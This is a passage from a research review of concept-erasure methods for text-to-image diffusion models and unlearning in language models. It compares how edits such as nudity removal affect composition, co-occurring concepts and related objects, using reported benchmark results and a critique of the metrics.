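| Could the score see a relation? | people could; CLIPScore and the classifiers could not | TIFA could, in part | CLIP could not; captions might | CLIPScore could not |

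Nobody tested swapped roles. The only human-rated score, for CoGFD, covered just harmful prompts, so it cannot show whether harmless relations between the same participants survived the edit.

### When erasing the co-occurrence is enough

CoGFD erases a co-occurrence, both by definition and in its experiments. GrOCE erases words. Moderator's arithmetic could in principle isolate a relation, but its test results would be the same if it had removed a co-occurrence. TRuST's cat example is the only result that suggests an edit erased something narrower than a co-occurrence, and a rule about three words would explain it equally well.

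The difference matters in practice because harmless scenes can contain all the same concepts. A perfect edit against {kid, drink, wine} would also remove a family dinner where the parents drink wine and the kid drinks juice. An edit against {soldier, gun, child} would remove a soldier threatening a child, but also an armed soldier carrying a child to safety, which a news illustrator may well need.

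Sometimes little is lost by erasing a combination of concepts regardless of how they are related. A developer who wants to prevent sexual images of children has no reason to preserve any relation between a child and a sexual act, so it is right to erase every combination of the two. Nie and colleagues' copyright examples are similar, since a man, blue tights and a red cape together suggest Superman and their roles don't matter. A drawing app for young children could also reasonably give up images of wine at family dinners, even if a general-purpose generator should not.

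Erasing the co-occurrence can be safer than erasing the relation. An edit that removed only the act of drinking could still allow "Underage teen with a cocktail", which HarmfulCmb lists as underage drinking. Prompts often leave the harmful action unstated, and the viewer infers it. Erasing the co-occurrence blocks these cases, but it also blocks some harmless ones.

A combination of concepts is the wrong target for an edit when the harm depends on who does what and swapping the roles gives an ordinary scene, as when a dog chasing a child becomes a child chasing a dog. For other combinations, a developer can estimate how much harmless use an edit would affect before making it, by searching past prompts for those that contain every concept in the set and counting how many are harmless.

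## What erasure does to co-occurring concepts and other relations

Several audits have used harmless prompts, including some about positions and actions, to test models from which a single concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, had been erased. None of the edits targeted a relation, but the audits show which neighbouring content an edit tends to damage.

### Nudity removal and harmless prompts

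In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) compared 17 edits that remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured erasure on 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity. They then ran T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, leaving out any prompt that mentioned nudity, to see whether the edited models could still handle requests like "a green banana and a brown dog".

The reported average falls on T2I-CompBench++ are 41.4% for 2D position, 29.4% for colour and 6.6% for non-spatial relations, which are mostly actions such as holding or wearing. Averaging the scores of the 17 individual edits gives slightly smaller falls of 38%, 26% and 6%. A few badly damaged models account for much of the average fall. The median falls were 31% for position, 15% for colour and 1.6% for non-spatial relations.

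The table shows seven of the edits. The first column gives the percentage of nudity prompts on which the edit worked, and the others give percentage changes from the unedited model. SPM adds a very small adapter to the model, and the ResAlign row shows the version designed to preserve other abilities.

| Edit | Nudity erased | Average of all categories | 2D position | Colour | Non-spatial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
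| SPM | 59.0 | +0.4 | +7.2 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 93.5 | +1.2 | −21.6 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.0 | −31.2 | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| ResAlign | 100 | −2.8 | −11.4 | −8.7 | −0.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100 | −36.6 | −55.5 | −52.0 | −5.4 |
| SalUn | 100 | −48.2 | −75.8 | −66.1 | −10.4 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | −83.7 | −100 | −97.1 | −36.2 |

Erasure doesn't have to damage composition heavily. Unified Concept Editing, ACE and ResAlign each erased nudity for more than 93% of the prompts with little change to the average composition score. The results for SPM and SalUn do suggest a trade-off, since SPM left composition intact but missed 41% of the nudity prompts, while SalUn missed none but lost almost half of its composition score.

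However, losses on position have little effect on the average, because the unedited model scores only 0.117 on 2D position, compared with 0.449 on counting and 0.397 on texture. If an edit reduced the position score to zero and left the others unchanged, the average across the eight categories would fall by less than 5%. Unified Concept Editing lowered the position score by a fifth but still raised the average, because the shape and texture scores rose.

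### Misplaced objects and missing objects

A position score falls if objects are in the wrong places or if one is missing. GenEval has a separate task for prompts that only name two objects. Unified Concept Editing lost 24% on that task, about as much as it lost on position in T2I-CompBench++, so missing objects could explain the whole drop in its position score. ACE lost only 2% on two objects but 31% on position. This makes it the best candidate in the audit for an edit that damaged the model's ability to position objects, although the two benchmarks use different prompts and detectors.

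GenEval's position task can't settle the question, because even the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 almost always fails it, scoring 0.033. Ghosh and colleagues wrote 100 position prompts, and evaluators normally generate four images for each, according to *ReNO* (2024), a paper on improving fast image generators. A score of 0.033 is therefore about 13 correct images out of 400. The average reported after editing, 0.022, is about nine, so the apparent loss of one third is roughly four images. Chance could easily change a count of 13 by three or four. Every edit is also compared with the same 13 images, so if the unedited model scored high by chance, all the edits would look harmful.

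The unedited model may not have been using the position words at all. When a prompt only names two objects, the model draws both in 35% of images. If it placed them at random in one of the four directions, about 9% of images would be correct. The real figure is lower, partly because GenEval rejects objects that are too close together. These results are therefore better evidence that crowded scenes lose objects than that models forget "left" and "above".

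### Why actions look almost unharmed

The small fall on non-spatial relations is weak evidence that one action can be edited without affecting the rest, because the metric is almost certainly CLIPScore. The unedited model scores 0.308 in the audit. Huang and colleagues report 0.3079 for the same model with CLIPScore, and more than 0.74 with either of the two multimodal language models they used as judges.

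Their results also show that CLIPScore can greatly understate damage. They tested Composable Diffusion, which combines concepts but often blends a prompt's subjects together. On non-spatial relations, its CLIPScore was 5% lower than that of plain Stable Diffusion 2, while its ratings were 38% lower from GPT-4V, one of the judge models, and 17% lower from people. A 6% fall in CLIPScore in the audit could therefore mean serious damage.

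Part of the problem is that CLIPScore stays well above zero even for useless images. EraseDiff lost 97% of its colour score and all of its position score, but still scored 0.197 on non-spatial relations. If an unrelated image scores roughly 0.197, the average edit lost 16% of the usable range. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) had already warned about this narrow range in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, which shares three authors with the audit. They found a correlation of 0.439 between CLIPScore and human ratings on non-spatial relations, though the best of the 12 metrics they tested reached only 0.535.

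Actions might still appear to survive better than positions when measured with more accurate metrics. People rated the unedited model's images for these prompts 0.97 out of 1 on average, so the prompts are easy. If an edit destroyed the model's ability to assign roles, these prompts would barely show it, because the objects alone often determine who does what.

### When "person" disappears with nudity

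Harmless versions of the erased prompts test precision more closely. Komaei Koma and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite nudity prompts to remove only the nudity, such as changing "a naked man" to "a man". They scored the images with BVQA, the question-answering metric that T2I-CompBench++ also uses for colour. Unified Concept Editing lost 2% on the rewritten prompts and ACE lost 15%. A version of ResAlign that prioritises safety lost 41%, but only 6% on colour in unrelated prompts. ESD showed the reverse, losing 27% on colour and only 9% on the rewritten prompts.

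Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, studied the harmless concepts that usually appear alongside an erased one, such as a person alongside nudity. They found that some models edited to erase nudity no longer draw a recognisable person when the prompt asks for one. They call these co-occurring concepts CARE and propose a score for how well an edit preserves them.

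To compute the CARE score, they choose one harmless concept $w^*$, such as "person", and generate $S$ images from prompts that contain it. CLIP then compares each image $x_s$ with $w^*$ and with a set $O$ of 80 unrelated object names. The score is the share of images for which $w^*$ wins:

$$\text{CARE} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\mathrm{CLIP}(x_s, w^*) = \max_{w \in \{w^*\} \cup O} \mathrm{CLIP}(x_s, w)\right].$$

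Guessing would score about 0.01. CLIP is a reasonable way to score the images here because the test only requires identifying which object is present. The score correlated at 0.905 with human counts of the images that contained the concept.

For "person", the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.97. Most edits to remove nudity scored between 0.79 and 0.96, but AdvUnlearn scored 0.36 and STEREO, an edit designed to withstand attacks, scored 0.11. People could still find human figures in many of STEREO's images, but the figures were so degraded that CLIP often didn't recognise them.

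Common measures of general quality can miss this kind of loss. STEREO's CLIPScore on ordinary captions was only 7% below the original model's. After MACE, another erasure method, removed Van Gogh's style, the score for "stars" fell from 0.89 to 0.05, but FID improved.

The result for AdvUnlearn is less certain. When Kim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with SigLIP in place of CLIP, AdvUnlearn had the highest score in their table, 0.80 compared with 0.47 for the unedited model. Their text, however, states that the ranking of the methods stayed consistent, with AdvUnlearn still the weakest. Either the table contains an error or the score depends heavily on which encoder computes it. STEREO scores lower than the unedited model with both encoders.

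### Protecting the words that appear with the target

Kim and colleagues' remedy, ReCARE, uses pictures of the target to build a list of harmless words to protect. CLIP finds the words in its vocabulary that best match each picture, and the method keeps those that come up most often. It then groups these words and discards the groups closest to and furthest from the target. The closest group contains words like "naked". A second pass removes any remaining words that are too similar to the target.

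Training uses the remaining words in two ways. One part of the loss keeps the noise predictions for prompts such as "a photo of a person" close to the original model's. The other part moves the predictions for "nudity" towards those for the protected words, with the nudity direction subtracted. It does the same for vectors, learned from example images, that would otherwise bring nudity back.

ReCARE scored 0.94 on "person". An attack that learns a new input vector for nudity succeeded 11% of the time against ReCARE and 20% against STEREO. Without ReCARE's two filtering steps, the "person" score fell to 0.88 and the attack succeeded 27% of the time. The same attack succeeded 45% of the time against Unified Concept Editing and 57% against the unedited model, so although Unified Concept Editing did little damage to composition, its erasure was fairly shallow.

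ReCARE would be hard to apply to "a child drinking wine". The words closest to that target presumably include "child", "drinking" and "wine", so the filter might discard the words that most need protection. CoGFD avoids this problem by naming the parts to protect, but like ReCARE it protects only single concepts.

### Attributes that move to another object

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* shows that erasing an object can also change how the model depicts the rest of the prompt. Its benchmark tests six erasure methods with prompts that give an attribute to one object but not another, such as "a blue couch and a potted plant". Erasing "couch" should remove the couch and leave the plant looking normal, but it often turns the plant blue.

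The unedited model already gave the attribute to the wrong object in about 35% of images. After erasure, it did so in 52% to 62%, depending on the method and the judge. The model's attention maps suggest that this happens because the generator still receives the adjective but has only one object left to apply it to. When "bench" was erased from a prompt about a wooden bench and a bird, attention for the word "wooden" moved to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

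Roles might move in a similar way. If an edit erased "dog" but left "chasing", a prompt about a dog and a cat chasing a child could sensibly produce a picture in which only the cat chases the child. But a prompt about a dog chasing a child might produce a child chasing something, because the action would still need a participant. Nobody has tested this, and the benchmark leaves out people.

Tests with compositional variants of the target showed that the edits erased both too little and too much. Models edited to erase "bird" still drew "a red bird", while those edited to erase "blue couch" could no longer draw "a blue chair", which should have been preserved. Across everything the edits were supposed to preserve, accuracy fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the largest drops for the concepts closest to the target.

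### How far damage spreads to related concepts

Two other benchmarks help to separate concepts that resemble the target from those that merely appear with it. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) took the 100 dictionary entries closest to each erased concept in CLIP's embedding space and prompted the edited models for a photo of each. The unedited model drew the right thing 59% of the time, compared with 13% to 54% for the seven editing methods. Some of the losses would be hard to predict without CLIP. The cartoon character Pikachu and a banana have little in common except that they are yellow, but after Receler, one of the seven methods, erased Pikachu, the model drew a banana correctly in one image out of ten, down from eight.

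Erasure affected other objects named in the same prompt as the target much less. Moon and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether each of these objects was present, and the share present was 56% before erasure and between 50% and 60% after it. Removing one object can even help the others appear, because the generator has less to fit into the picture. The check covered only whether the objects appeared, so the relations between them could have changed.

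Erasure mainly harmed concepts close to the target in CLIP's space and did little harm to concepts that were only named alongside it. This suggests that erasing a relation could also damage harmless relations between the same participants, since these are probably closer to the target than a banana is to Pikachu.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) also tested pairs of concepts that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon. After one member of a pair was erased, CLIP recognised the other in 58% to 71% of images for four of the five methods, down from 89%. With the fifth, Unified Concept Editing, the figure was 86%. For objects that look alike, such as cats and tigers, recognition fell from 85% to about 65% with the same four methods, but only to 83% with Unified Concept Editing. However, CLIP still recognised the supposedly erased object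 in 42% of Unified Concept Editing's images, so the method preserved related concepts partly because its erasure was incomplete.

One way to limit this damage is to add the neighbours to the list of concepts to preserve. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" while protecting "tiger", "panther" and other similar animals one at a time. The protected animals partly recovered, but the cat gradually came back. Protecting unrelated things, such as a house or a boat, didn't prevent the damage. The evidence for the cat's return is a set of example images, but the result fits the earlier calculation, in which protecting a close neighbour made the target harder to move. A relation edit would probably face the same trade-off between protecting neighbours and erasing the target.

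### Separating harmful and harmless uses in language models

If weak text encoders were the only obstacle, edits to language models should be much more selective. Zhang and McCoy's probes could identify the subject, verb and object of a sentence in all six models they tested. The test in *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) is a useful comparison, although it covers harmful and harmless uses of a concept rather than relations.

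Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and social engineering. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept. Kale and Harris first fine-tuned models on both halves, then applied four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 1, and the separation score is

$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness on harmless queries} - \text{harmfulness on harmful queries} .$$

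The table shows results for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from the harmful answers, while RMU disturbs its internal vectors for harmful text and holds them steady for harmless text. The last two rows show reference models that started from the original model and never learned the harmful answers.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
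| Both halves, before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half plus refusals of harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Like the harshest image edits, gradient ascent removed most of the useful answers along with the harmful ones. RMU separated the two best of the four unlearning methods, but its score was only half that of the model trained on harmless examples alone.

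The refusal-trained model is the more informative comparison because it had to treat the two uses of a concept differently, and it did so better than any unlearned model. The original Llama must therefore represent enough of the difference for training to exploit, and the unlearning methods didn't fully use it. This is good evidence that a weak encoder isn't the only reason edits spill over. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because refusal training had extra examples of what to do and Kale and Harris didn't tune the unlearning methods for each model.

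Their task should also have been easier than separating two prompts that differ only in who is chasing whom, because the harmful and harmless queries use different words. An older model, GPT-3.5, wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a difference in style could also help a model tell them apart.

In Kale and Harris's tests, RMU did not become more selective as the Qwen language model grew from 3 billion to 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Separation after unlearning rose from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53, but separation before unlearning also rose, from −0.13 to 0.08 to 0.17. RMU therefore added 0.39, 0.29 and 0.36, with no upward trend. Because the larger models started with better separation, their higher final scores don't show that better representations make edits more precise.
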